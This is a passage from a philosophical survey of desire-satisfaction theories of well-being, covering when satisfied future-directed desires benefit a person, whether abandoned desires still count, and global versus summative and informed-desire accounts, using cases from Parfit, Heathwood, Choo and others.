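Lin compares Dorsey's principle with a similar one, on which nobody benefits from an event unless they desire it when it happens. That principle leads to concurrentism, so defenders of the time-of-desire view must reject it, even though they accept the resonance constraint. Lin concludes that a desire theorist can likewise accept the constraint and reject Dorsey's principle. Choo answers that Dorsey's principle is better supported than the similar one, because the constraint is meant to prevent people from benefiting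 while they are indifferent to the supposed good. It therefore applies at the time of the benefit and doesn't require people to want the event while it is happening. Living in Japan engaged Gary when he was twenty-one, even though it was still in the future.

Dorsey objects that Lin's principle would make Gary benefit at thirty, when both conditions have held but he no longer cares. Choo points out that the principle gives only a necessary condition for benefiting, so it rules out Gary benefiting before thirty without implying that he benefits at thirty.

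Bruckner raises a more difficult challenge. He thinks truths about the future can satisfy a desire now. Suppose in 2025 Eve wants to become pregnant in 2026, and she will. Since it is already true in 2025 that she will become pregnant, Bruckner counts her desire as satisfied in 2025. He compares this to a shooting, which counts as a killing only if the victim later dies. If he is right, the time-of-desire view meets Lin's principle after all.

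Choo replies that Eve doesn't yet have what she wants in 2025, because she wants to be pregnant, not for a statement about 2026 to be true. He also argues that if the truth about her future pregnancy is enough for her desire to be satisfied, the truth about her future desire should be enough too. In 1999 it was already true that she would want to be pregnant in 2025 and that she would be pregnant in 2026, but it would be absurd to say that her desire was satisfied in 1999.

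The argument about 1999 is weaker than it looks. Choo challenges his opponents to explain why the desire must exist at the time of the benefit when its object need not, but Dorsey's principle, which Choo accepts, explains this. Eve cannot benefit in 1999 because she has no such desire then. The better objection is that she hasn't got anything she wants in 2025. Bruckner suspects that some objections of this kind rest on hedonistic intuitions, which most desire theorists want to correct. But one can hold that Eve must become pregnant before she benefits without holding that she must feel anything.

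Chappell (2013), in *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires*, makes the time-of-desire view seem less strange by asking for whose sake the event is desirable. If living in Japan is good for Gary because he wanted it at twenty-one, it is desirable for the sake of Gary at twenty-one, not Gary at thirty, who doesn't care. Chappell uses the date only to identify who benefits. This plausibly explains whose desire we would be honouring, but it doesn't show that Gary was doing better at twenty-one than we would otherwise have thought.

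Choo's view has its own awkward case, which Bradley raised in 2016. You want the New York Yankees to win the World Series, and they do, in October. You are stranded in Antarctica and don't know what month it is. On Choo's view, you benefit now if it is November but not if it is September. On the concurrentist view, you benefit only in October. Bradley thinks the month should make no difference, and he takes this as a sign that enjoyment matters, not desire.

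A desire theorist can resist this conclusion. Suppose the event is your spouse's affair instead of a baseball victory. If the affair begins in October, your spouse has not betrayed you in September, whether or not you know the date. People who think an undiscovered affair harms its victim already accept that unknown facts about timing can matter.

### The size of the benefit

Forcehimes argues that the later-time view gives implausible answers about how much people benefit. He assumes that the size of a benefit should in some way match the strength of the desire.

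On Lin's final version of the view, you begin to benefit once you have had the desire and its object has happened, and you keep benefiting for as long as you are alive and either the desire or its object is still present. For example, on Monday you might start wanting your country to hold the record for Olympic gold medals, then lose interest at the end of Wednesday. If your country holds the record from Tuesday to the end of Friday, you benefit from Tuesday to Friday, even though you no longer care on Thursday and Friday.

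Ending the benefit on Wednesday instead would have an odd result. If you had had the desire only during the previous month, then on the later-time view you would benefit from Tuesday to Friday. Having the desire more recently would therefore make the benefit shorter.

Suppose the desire has a strength of 12. Forcehimes considers two ways of assigning amounts to the four days and compares the original story with one in which you die at midnight on Wednesday.

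| Method | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 12 among the days | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Same, but you die on Wednesday | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Give 12 for each day | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Same, but you die on Wednesday | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

If we divide the total among the days, dying on Wednesday makes your Tuesday twice as good, although nothing about Tuesday has changed. Dividing it this way also conflicts with another principle Lin uses to support the view, that you are not receiving a benefit now if one of its necessary conditions might never hold. On Tuesday it is not yet settled whether you will die on Wednesday, so it is not yet settled whether you are receiving 3 or 6.

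Giving the full amount for each day avoids this problem, but it can make a desire held for one day count as much as one held for life. Suppose that at five you read a book about space and form a very weak desire, of strength 1, that we are not alone in the universe. Other beings exist and will outlast you. If you keep the desire until you die at seventy-five, it yields more than 25,000 units of well-being, one for each day. If you instead lose it the day after you form it and never think about the matter again, the beings still exist, so you get the same amount on the later-time view.

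Forcehimes objects that abandoning the desire makes no difference to the total benefit. He doesn't object to a weak desire adding up to a lot over a lifetime. The time-of-desire view and Choo's view both avoid this problem because, on each, the benefit ends when the desire does. A defender of the later-time view could reduce the daily benefit after the desire is gone, but would then have to explain why a desire of strength zero should provide any benefit.

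### Distance in space and distance in time

Like Dorsey, Choo compares distance in time with distance in space and counts the comparison against concurrentism. Dorsey's version concerns distance from the person's experience, but Choo thinks physical distance is a better comparison.

Bradley answers that we have a notion of how well off someone is at a time but not of how well off they are at a place. Nobody says "I am better off here than there" in this sense, except perhaps about a part of the body. It therefore isn't arbitrary to look only at what is happening now when we ask how things are going for someone now.

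Choo replies that this confuses the question of whether a benefit has a location with the question of whether distance between a desire and its object prevents a benefit. The fact that well-being has dates but no places answers only the first. Choo is right that Bradley needs a further argument to show that Helen cannot benefit at fifty from something she did at twenty. But the comparison with space doesn't show that she does benefit, and it can't support Choo's view over the time-of-desire view, on which distance in time makes no difference in either direction. Choo excludes Gary's desire because of the two principles, not the nine years between the desire and the move.

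### Benefits without a date

The two principles rule out every date for Gary's benefit, but he might still benefit at no particular time. Dorsey describes a view he calls "concurrentism lite", on which satisfying a desire about the future is good for a person, but is good for them at a particular time only if they still have the desire at that time. He objects that, on this view, a large share of people's benefits would have no date.

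Choo considers a similar combination, in which desires about the past and present produce dated benefits and desires about the future produce undated ones. He finds it odd for a benefit to be undated when both the desire and its object have dates. However, Bykvist's example of hard work followed by gratitude has the same feature, since the work and the gratitude both have dates. Choo also asks why only desires about the future should produce undated benefits. His own principles suggest an answer, because they leave no possible date for such a benefit.

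Choo's remaining objection is that Gary doesn't seem to benefit at all, whether at a particular time or not. This is convincing when the desire is a young man's enthusiasm for Japan, but less so for an example elsewhere in the article. Choo wants to take care of his wife when they are old, whether or not he will want to then. If he does take care of her after he has stopped wanting to, one could reasonably think that his life went better in a way that mattered to him.

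Similar doubts arise about the dead. People generally think we should respect their wills, but Choo denies that carrying out a will benefits the person who made it. He thinks desire theorists should explain the duty to respect wills in some other way, and mentions Dorsey's proposal that it comes from reasons of friendship.

A more radical position is that no benefit occurs at a particular time. Bramble (2021) claims that a person's well-being at a time could depend only on the intrinsic state of the world at that time. Achievement and knowledge exist at a moment only because of what happens at other moments, so they could not make anyone well off at a moment. Bramble concludes that there is no such thing as well-being at a time. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, calls this very surprising, because we would have to treat all talk of a life that starts badly and gets better as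 nonsense. Choo adds that social scientists claim to measure how people's well-being changes over time.

### Whether a life is improving

In October 1980, Ronald Reagan asked Americans whether they were better off than four years earlier. Bradley uses this example to show that we need an account of well-being at a time, because we can't answer Reagan's question with a theory that only ranks whole lives.

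If Gary's life at twenty-one and his life at thirty are equally good apart from the move to Japan, the answer to the timing question determines whether his life has improved by thirty. On the time-of-desire view, the move makes twenty-one the better age, so his life has got worse. On the time-of-object and later-time views, it has improved. On Choo's view and the concurrentist view, it has stayed the same, because the move does him no good. It has also stayed the same if the benefit belongs to a fusion of the two times or has no date, although the move then still adds good to his life as a whole.

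Some philosophers think that an improving life is better than a declining one that contains the same amount of good. If they are right, the date of a benefit can affect how good the whole life is. The date can also affect judgements of harm. Bradley mentions an account on which we harm a person if we make them worse off than they were before. Together with the time-of-desire view, this account seems to imply that the company harms Gary by sending him to Japan. The move raises his well-being at twenty-one, so at thirty he is worse off than he was at twenty-one, even though the move has only satisfied an old desire.

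The time-of-desire view also makes it hard to find out how someone is doing. If Eve answers a survey in 2025 about her current well-being, the correct answer depends partly on whether she becomes pregnant in 2026. Choo cites the philosopher Owen King, who argues that this kind of dependence on the future conflicts with how researchers study well-being.

For a manager deciding whether to send Gary to Japan, whether the trip would benefit him matters more than when. On the time-of-desire, time-of-object, later-time and fusion views, his old desire is a reason to send him even though he no longer cares. On Choo's view and the concurrentist view, Gary's good gives the manager no such reason.

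## Whether abandoned desires still count

By the time Gary moved to Japan, he no longer cared about living there. Brandt raised the same difficulty with the example of his six-year-old son, who decides that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody planning for the boy's lifetime good would pay attention to this wish, and at fifty he will probably ignore it too, if he remembers it.

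Brandt concluded that maximising desire satisfaction over a lifetime is not an intelligible aim if desires change. To maximise something, we have to know what to include in the total. If we include a boy's wish to go on a ride when he is grown, it counts in favour of the ride even if the man dreads it. If we leave it out, we need a rule that doesn't also exclude wishes that matter, and Brandt found none. But Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes his remark that in some cases it seems plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether", and complains that Brandt never explains what he means by "altogether".

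### Parfit's challenge to prudence

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses abandoned desires to attack the self-interest theory of rationality, on which each of us should do whatever would be best for ourselves over our whole lives. Its defenders often appeal to temporal neutrality, the idea that the date of a desire makes no difference to the reasons it gives us. If they also accept desire theory, they must say that we have most reason to do what will best fulfil all the desires of our lives. Parfit asks whether this includes desires we have lost, which we can often still fulfil. People who think that only pleasure is good don't face this question, because nobody can improve a past experience.

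Some past desires, such as a wish to swim when the moon rises, are easy to set aside because we wanted them fulfilled only if we still had them. Parfit thinks this is often true of desires that we expect to please us if fulfilled or distress us if frustrated, because once the desire is gone we will feel neither pleasure nor distress.

Other desires don't depend on whether the person will keep having them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed even if that happens after he has stopped caring.

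Some desire theorists would exclude this desire because it isn't about his own life, so Parfit adds a case in which the desire is. For fifty years a man works and pays to save Venice, and his two strongest desires are that the city be saved and that he be one of its saviours. He wants both even if he later stops caring about them. Then a new passion takes over, and he does stop caring. If all the desires of his life count equally, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, those of the previous fifty years may outweigh those of his few remaining years. The self-interest theorist would then have to tell him that it is irrational to stop paying, even though he doesn't want to continue and never will again.

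The self-interest theorist could reply that someone who abandoned a desire must have changed his mind about what is worth wanting, and that we can disregard desires based on value judgements we now reject. Parfit finds this plausible except when we regard our change of mind as a corruption. If I think my judgement is getting worse, I should give more weight to what I used to value. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems. But if I can disregard my old values because I now reject them, I can also disregard values that I reject now but expect to hold at sixty, which the self-interest theory doesn't allow.

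The reply also doesn't cover every lost desire. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted most to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. He lost this desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. People can care strongly about only a few of the things worth caring about, and their concern can shift from one to another. Neither the persistence condition nor a change of values explains why he should ignore his old desire. A self-interest theorist who insists on temporal neutrality has to say that he has a strong reason to write poems now, which Parfit expects most people to find hard to believe. The theorist could instead admit that we can ignore a desire because we no longer have it, but then it is hard to explain why we must give full weight to desires we don't have yet.

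This is a good argument against combining the self-interest theory with desire theory, but it doesn't settle what was good for him. One can accept that the older man has no reason to write poems and still think his life would have gone better in one respect if he had become a poet.

### Whether the lost desires were conditional all along

A desire theorist could avoid all this by claiming that every abandoned desire was conditional on the person continuing to have it. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, explains that a conditional desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated when its condition fails. Brandt's son would then lose nothing by staying off the roller coaster at fifty, and the theorist would need no special rule about past desires.

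Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that desires conditional on their own persistence are common, because wanting to swim tonight on condition that one still wants to swim tonight seems complicated. He adds that changes of preference are not good evidence for such conditions, since people may still have the old desire and have simply acquired a stronger one. The first doubt is not decisive, because people can often say whether they would still want something after a change of heart, even if they have never thought about it. The second matters more, because if the old desire survives in a weaker form, the person hasn't abandoned it, and the desire theorist can count it in the ordinary way.

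Personal ideals, such as Bykvist's wish to be honest, are the clearest counterexamples to the claim that all abandoned desires were conditional. Asker gives the example of wanting to remain a Buddhist in old age, whatever one wants by then. Someone with this desire may later convert to Christianity and lose it, but that doesn't show the desire was conditional.

Choo thinks that however this dispute turns out, he can deny that Gary benefits. If all desires about the future are conditional, nobody can satisfy one after losing it. If some are unconditional, Choo relies on his intuition that Gary wouldn't benefit even if his desire were one of them. The first half of this argument is sound, but the second depends on our reaction to Gary. It takes some effort to imagine a young man who wants to live in Japan whether or not he will like the idea when he gets there. Readers may treat his desire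 as conditional even though they are told not to, and they could easily react differently to the Buddhist.

### Projects and past selves

Bykvist argued in 2003 that we can avoid the absurd results without excluding past preferences just because they are past. He was defending preference utilitarians, who think the fundamental moral goal is for people to get what they want, but he pointed out that others face the same problem. If a happy life includes success in one's lifetime ambitions, we have to decide what to do when people form new ones. Bykvist doesn't think every old desire counts, and Choo lists him among the philosophers who think people don't benefit in cases like Gary's.

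Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that old projects in particular still count. He thinks prudence permits a bias towards the present and future for some goods but requires temporal neutrality for long-term projects. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, sets out Dorsey's argument as follows. If I start knitting a sweater today, I need my future self to finish it, so I expect that self to recognise my effort and cooperate. But I am also the future self of the person who started last year's projects. If I expect this cooperation but give none to my past self, I am like someone who expects others to return a favour but refuses to return one.

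Kauppinen objects that Dorsey treats a person's past and present selves as distinct at one point and as the same at another. If they are distinct, someone else started last year's sweater, so I can't owe it to *myself* to finish it. If they are the same, there was never a puzzle about why I should care about my past efforts.

This objection probably affects how Dorsey states the argument more than the argument itself. It is still inconsistent to demand that my future self stay loyal to my present projects while I give no weight to my past ones. But I can avoid the inconsistency by demanding less, for example by taking up knitting on the understanding that I will stop when it bores me. The argument therefore works only for people who want their present projects completed even if they later lose interest.

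Kauppinen offers a different reason to care about the past, based on effort rather than desire. If I wanted at eleven to ride a roller coaster on my fiftieth birthday, and at fifty I dread it, the ride does me no good. But suppose I spent years trying to publish a collection of poems and then gave up. If a friend now finds a publisher, I benefit, because my earlier work has contributed to a success instead of going to waste.

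Not every past investment works this way. If I buy a $120 ticket to see one band and am then given a ticket to see a band I prefer on the same night, going to the first concert doesn't make the $120 noticeably better spent, because buying a ticket takes too little effort for success to matter much.

This distinction gives plausible results in Parfit's cases. In one case he works for fifty years to save Venice, while in another he does nothing to help a stranger he met on a train. Whether his childhood desire to be a poet still matters would depend on how seriously he pursued it.

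However, Kauppinen is no longer defending desire theory. On his view, worthwhile aims are especially important, and later events can improve the past without fulfilling any past desire. In one of his examples, Jerry, a lawyer, was an addict in his twenties and wanted only to get drunk or high. By using what he learned then to work with young people who have similar problems, he can make those years less of a waste. Dorsey's account doesn't allow this, because Jerry isn't completing any project he had then. If Kauppinen is right about Jerry, the benefit to the writer whose poems finally appear may also have little to do with the writer's old desire.

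### The wishes of the dead

People who believe that death is the end can't want something to happen afterwards only on the condition that they will still want it then. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and that a flood destroys it after his death. A desire theorist who counts desires about one's own life would say that his life went less well than we had believed, because his work was in vain. Parfit finds both this claim and its denial defensible. He suspects that people who deny it assume that something can be bad for a person only if it affects their experience.

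Parfit's willingness to take the dead seriously may seem inconsistent with his treatment of the living. If we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and the dead no longer care about anything, it seems not to matter whether later events fulfil or frustrate their desires. In *Past desires and the dead* (2005), Luper suspects that many readers, including Mark Vorobej in *Past desires* (1998), think Parfit is committed to this reasoning. Luper replies that the argument rests on an equivocation and doesn't commit Parfit to its conclusion, but he also has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring past desires.

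Someone may "no longer care" about saving Venice because he has turned to other concerns, or because he died still wanting to save it. We can set aside the living man's old desire in favour of what he wants now, but the dead man has no newer desires to replace his. We can therefore give weight to the wishes of the dead without giving any to desires that living people have abandoned.

The comparison is also limited because Parfit was asking what people have reason to do about their own past desires. The dead can't act, so we can only ask whether fulfilling their desires is good for them and whether other people should do it.

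### Counting past preferences never, always or sometimes

Preference utilitarians have to weigh past preferences against everyone's present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether they should always, sometimes or never treat the two kinds equally, so that only strength determines which preference to satisfy.

One reason to say that abandoned desires never count would be that only the pleasure of getting what we want has value, and we get no such pleasure when a desire we have lost is satisfied. But then a father's desire for his daughters to be happy would count only to the extent that he enjoys their happiness. And if this pleasure is valuable, other pleasures should be valuable too, including those that don't come from satisfying a desire, and accepting that means giving up pure preference utilitarianism.

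The view that abandoned desires always count faces a problem in the case of Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to strongly oppose selling. She recently changed her mind and now somewhat favors it, but less strongly than she once opposed it. If only the strength of a desire matters, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister now to satisfy a preference she no longer has.

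Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a choice between two worlds. In one, living beings have the pleasures they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted still exist. If their preferences were strong enough, always counting past desires would mean favouring the world without anyone in it.

If past preferences count only sometimes, we need a way to decide which ones count or how far to discount them. Excluding those that are conditional on the person still having them doesn't help, because they can't be satisfied once the person has lost them. Another proposal is to count a past preference only if satisfying it doesn't frustrate a present one. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this conflicts with a view of value he associates with the philosopher G. E. Moore, on which anything valuable in itself has the same value in every situation, whatever it competes with.

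A desire theorist concerned only with one person's good could reject Moore's view and keep the proposal. Tom could then sell the house. But the proposal also implies that the slightest present reluctance to send another payment would override fifty years of devotion to Venice, and anyone who wants past desires to count will think this gives them too little weight.

Rønnow-Rasmussen sketches a last possibility: satisfying different preferences produces different kinds of value, and we judge each preference on its own merits. He doubts that a utilitarian could accept this. He thinks the answer that abandoned desires never count perhaps fits our intuitions best, but finds none of the three answers entirely satisfactory.

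### What a change of mind does

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that abandoned desires count and denies that this is absurd. Asker explains Boonin's view with Heathwood's example of a man who wanted rock music at his fiftieth birthday party but now prefers easy listening. Suppose the man's old desire was unconditional. If we play easy listening, we satisfy more of the desires he has from that day on, but we frustrate one of the desires he has had over his life as a whole. Boonin thinks we harm him only with respect to his desires over his whole life, and that this conclusion is acceptable once we distinguish the two senses of harm.

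Asker replies with a case in which the distinction doesn't help. Andy wants someone to recite Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his eightieth birthday party. After careful thought, he changes his mind and wants her poem "On Aging" instead. Neither desire is conditional. A few days before the party, he has a stroke that leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. The choice of poem can't satisfy or frustrate any desire he has after the stroke, so both earlier desires affect only his life as a whole. If the two are otherwise equal, Boonin's view implies that it doesn't matter to Andy's good which poem his family recites. But it seems clear that they should recite "On Aging".

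Asker suggests that the best explanation is that Andy's first desire stopped counting when he changed his mind, while his second still counts because he lost it involuntarily. A concurrentist would say that neither poem benefits him and would have to explain the family's reason another way, perhaps as a matter of respect.

Asker also compares desires to promises. If I promise to display your paintings whatever happens, and you later tell me that you no longer care, I no longer have to display them. This comparison is less persuasive than the story about Andy. You can release me from the promise because I made it to you. Boonin could reply that an older person has no similar authority to release others from what the younger person wanted.

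The philosopher Douglas Portmore raises two objections to ignoring abandoned desires. If Andy had kept switching between the poems, the poem that counted would depend on when he happened to have the stroke. And a person who had worked towards a goal for years could make the desire for it irrelevant by suddenly becoming infatuated with something else. Asker answers that the principle at issue describes only one way people can be harmed, and that we can restrict it to stable, long-standing desires. This is enough for Asker's purpose of showing that events after death can harm people, but it leaves open whether frustrating the desire that the infatuated person gave up is also a harm.

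The two sides disagree about what happens to a desire when we change our minds. One side holds that we withdraw the old desire, as we might withdraw a request. The other holds that we simply start wanting something else, and that the old desire still counts because it was never conditional on our continuing to have it. The first view is convincing about Andy and Tom's sister, who reconsidered the same question and reached a different answer. It is harder to accept about Bricker's dying writer, who also reconsiders, but only in his last moments and after a lifetime of work.

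The first view doesn't clearly apply to people whose attention has merely moved elsewhere. Parfit never decided that he had been wrong to want to be a poet, and someone with a new passion need not think that saving Venice was a mistake. If only a change of judgement can cancel a desire, neither has cancelled their old one. We would need a different reason to set these desires aside, such as the concurrentist's claim that people benefit only from what they still want when it happens.

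## Whole-life preferences, ideal desires and lasting values

A person who has stopped thinking about saving Venice may still have a settled view about how their whole life should go. Some philosophers think such views are a better guide to a person's good than everyday desires, because the views change less. Others look to what the person would want if better informed, to what the person values, or to goods that don't depend on desire.

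### The harmless addiction

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory summative if it evaluates a life by adding up the person's satisfied and frustrated desires. Global theories count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. They exclude local desires, which are about a particular thing or moment within that life.

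Parfit prefers global theories, mainly because of a thought experiment about an addictive drug. Knowing that you accept a summative theory, he offers to make your life go better by getting you addicted. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. Your life will otherwise go on as before.

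Most people would refuse Parfit's offer of an addictive drug, and would regret the addiction if he injected them anyway. But their reluctance need not be very strong, since they would object only to the thought of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying supplies. Suppose your wish not to become an addict has a strength of 50, your later wish to be cured has a strength of 2 each day, and the desire for the drug that you satisfy each morning has a strength of 10. You lose 50 at the start and gain 8 every day after that, for a total of +2,870 after a year. A summative theorist has to say that the drug has improved your life. A global theory leaves out the morning desires and counts only the frustrated wishes. Parfit thinks we can leave out the morning desires because you already took them into account when you formed your preference against being addicted.

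He also considers the simpler repair of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This gives the right answer about the drug but the wrong one about pain. People in agony want it to stop, and they would rather not have that desire, because a sensation they didn't mind wouldn't be painful. Ignoring the desire would imply that agony can't be bad for them.

### Local desires and the trolley

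Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the addiction is as bad as it sounds. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The addict wants the injection while it is happening, so it ought to be pleasant. The case is then hard to distinguish from one in which a friend introduces you to a healthy food that you come to crave and can have every day. The word "addiction" may also bias our judgement, because real addictions cause distress or serious trouble.

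The addict still wishes to be cured. Heathwood compares this to a preference against innocent pleasures that someone has acquired from a severe religious upbringing. Ideally this person would get rid of the preference, but if they can't, they are better off enjoying the pleasures and putting up with mild disapproval of themselves. A theory that counted only the global preference would imply that the pleasures do them no good. This is a strong reason to count local desires as well as global ones, as a summative theory does.

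It is also unclear which preferences are global. Heathwood points out that few desires seem bigger than the hope of becoming a philosopher, but that hope isn't about one's whole life. If a preference counts as global when it is about some part of one's life considered as a whole, then the addict's preference for a single morning's injection can count too, and the global theorist loses the reason for excluding it.

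Parfit's other example is a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life in which every day is barely worth living. On a summative theory, which adds up satisfied desires, enough drab days will outweigh the fifty years. Parfit thinks the fifty years are better, and expects that he would globally prefer them whichever life he led. Heathwood replies that, on a summative theory, his frustrated wish for the fifty years would then count against every day of the endless life, and the small pleasures might not make up for it.

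If he had no such wish, Heathwood thinks the endless life would be better. A life of a hundred years seems clearly better than one of fifty superb years, even if each of the hundred years is only about 95% as good. We can repeat the step, doubling the length and losing another 5% of the quality each time. After ninety steps, each year is only about a hundredth as good as at the start. Someone who prefers the longer life at every step, but also prefers the first life to the last, has circular preferences. Global preferences can therefore fail to rank a person's possible lives even if they never change.

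Another problem is that people can prefer a future that is worse for them. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. You can divert it onto a side track, but you are standing on that track. You reflect that each of the five matters as much as you do, and you pull the lever. This is the outcome you most prefer, but you would have been better off letting the trolley continue.

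A summative theory can explain this, because dying prevents you from satisfying all the desires you would otherwise have gone on to satisfy. A theory based on your preference between the two futures seems to imply that dying was best for you. Heathwood concludes that Parfit's solution to the addiction case fails in the trolley case, while adding up future satisfactions handles the trolley case but fails in the addiction case.

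A global theorist could reply that only preferences about one's own life count, and that this preference is about the five workers. But you might also want not to live a life in which you let five people die to save yourself, and that preference is about your own life. Even a carefully considered preference between whole lives can express what a person thinks is right as well as what would be good for them.

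### What a person is attracted to

Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a walk but visits a depressed acquaintance instead. Since he goes voluntarily, in one sense he most wants to visit. But the visit doesn't appeal to him at all, and the walk does. A behavioural desire is a disposition to try to bring something about. Genuine attraction also involves finding the thing appealing and feeling at least some enthusiasm for it. On Heathwood's view, only satisfying desires of this second kind is good for us.

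Heathwood's verdict on the addict depends on what the morning desire is like. If it causes the addict to inject without the drug having any appeal, the addict resembles a man imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off and gets nothing out of it. Satisfying such an urge does no good, however strong it is, so the daily 10 in the sum becomes zero. If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that it is a benefit, much like a new hobby. His view therefore agrees with Parfit about the version of the case in which the drug seems most clearly worthless, without having to ignore all local desires.

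The distinction also helps explain sacrifices that people survive. For example, you might let a friend have the last slice of pizza, crave it all evening, and never wish you had chosen differently. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but Heathwood can say that you gave up something good for you, because the slice was what appealed to you.

In another of Heathwood's cases, a smoker gives up cigarettes for the sake of his health and spends a month craving them. At each moment he most wants, in the behavioural sense, not to smoke, and he doesn't. But he would call it a terrible month, and Heathwood agrees, because not smoking has no appeal for the smoker. If he dies at the end of the month from an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. A sensible plan for one's later self can make the present worse, which is hard to see if we count every deliberate choice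 as a satisfied desire.

Attraction can be less stable than commitment, however. Someone who spends thirty years compiling a dictionary may have long periods when the work doesn't appeal to them and they continue out of determination. If they feel nothing when they finish, Heathwood's restriction seems to give the achievement too little weight. The restriction also doesn't resolve conflicts between desires held at different times. At twenty, a person can be as strongly attracted to the idea of going on expeditions at seventy as they are to staying at home once they reach that age. Heathwood wants to count now-for-then desires as well as now-for-now ones, so both attractions would count.

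### Which whole-life preference?

In the addiction case, your global preference never changes, because you want not to be addicted both before and after the injection. Parfit also expects to prefer the fifty superb years in either life. But suppose that at twenty Nagel's adventurer wants his whole life to be adventurous, and at seventy he wishes it had all been quiet. Both preferences are global, so a global theorist needs to say when a person must hold a global preference for it to count.

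In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it when you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. This excludes the preferences of people you might have become but didn't. It doesn't settle the adventurer's case, because he has both of his preferences in the same life.

One option is to count the latest preference, because the old man has seen more of his life. Parfit trusted global preferences because the person had already taken the local desires into account, and a twenty-year-old can't do this for desires he doesn't know he will have. But an old man may have forgotten much of what he enjoyed when he was young. The value of his whole life would also depend too heavily on when he happened to die. Suppose that at sixty-nine he starts to wish he had lived a quiet life. His adventurous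 life would count as a success if he died at sixty-eight, but largely as a failure if he died at seventy. Similarly, Bricker's dying writer would, in his last few moments, cancel the importance of a lifetime's ambition.

Counting the preference held longest would avoid this and fit Mariqueo-Russell's observation that people seem to identify most closely with their long-standing desires. But it would put new preferences at a disadvantage. Suppose a woman wants to lead a devout life from the age of ten until she is fifty, then loses her faith and wants a secular one. The new preference won't have lasted as long as the old one until she is ninety. Until then, we would have to judge her secular years by a standard she has rejected.

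Mariqueo-Russell's stability adjustment, which depends on average strength as well as duration, would shorten the wait. If we multiply strength by years and her new preference is twice as strong, it catches up when she is seventy. Discounting the later years of each preference would make it catch up sooner. But anyone who thinks she withdrew the old preference when she changed her mind will see no reason for her to wait.

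The most promising option is to count the preference that the person has reflected on most carefully, whenever they held it. This would exclude a sudden infatuation or a deathbed mood. But it needs an account of good reflection. One possibility is that good reflection makes a person's desires more coherent, an idea that *The Desire Machine* discusses as a test of whether a change of desire is rational. Coherent desires don't contradict each other, for example, and don't include any that the person wishes they didn't have. But an adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of what they wanted at five, and most people think it is appropriate that those desires changed. Terrible desires can also be coherent, as when Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fits with everything else he wants.

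Even a better account of reflection would leave many conflicts unresolved. In his attitude matrices, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes at every time are equally autonomous, rational and informed, and that attitudes held at the same time don't conflict. The young and old selves can still disagree. Reflection gives us a reason to discount a carelessly formed preference, but the adventurer may have thought just as carefully at twenty as at seventy.

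### What a fully informed person would want

People often change their minds because they learn they were mistaken. Someone may want a house by the sea until they learn how often it floods. The economist John Harsanyi proposed going by rational desires, which Bykvist describes as those a person would have if they knew all the relevant empirical facts and reasoned rationally. On this view, we could ignore the wish for the house from the beginning, even if the person didn't learn about the flooding for twenty years.

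But even these ideal desires can change because, as Bykvist explains, they depend on a person's psychological make-up and what kind of person they are. The young adventurer could know exactly how a quiet old age would feel, including how much he would enjoy it, and still not want it. Parfit quotes a similar definition from Sidgwick, on which a person's future good is what he "would now desire" if he could accurately foresee and imagine the consequences of all his options. Because this definition depends on what he would desire now, the same person could get a different answer ten years later.

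We could define ideal desires so that they never change, for example by saying that an ideal person cares only about a fixed set of valuable things, each in proportion to its value. Bykvist objects that the person's attitudes would then be an "idle wheel", since we could work out what is good for them from a list of valuable things without knowing anything about what they want.

The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raise a different objection, that no single informed viewpoint can grasp very different lives. Knowing the facts about a life may not be enough to know what it is like to live it, and some experiences make others impossible. Consider a woman who has always lived in one village and never questioned its customs. To appreciate her life fully, an adviser would need to know what it is like to have no experience of any other. To compare it with life in a city,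 the adviser would also need to know what city life is like. Someone who somehow had both perspectives would be very different from the villager, and it isn't obvious why their preferences should determine what is good for her.

*The Desire Machine* raises a related difficulty for Dorsey's proposal to use people's judgements about the quality of lives they have actually experienced. Each person has lived only one life, so each has only one such judgement to go on. The old man can compare youth and old age more easily than the young man can, because he has experienced both, even if he remembers his youth badly. This gives us some reason to trust his comparison more. But he still makes it with an old man's tastes, and better information about his youth wouldn't necessarily make him like it.

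### Values and identity

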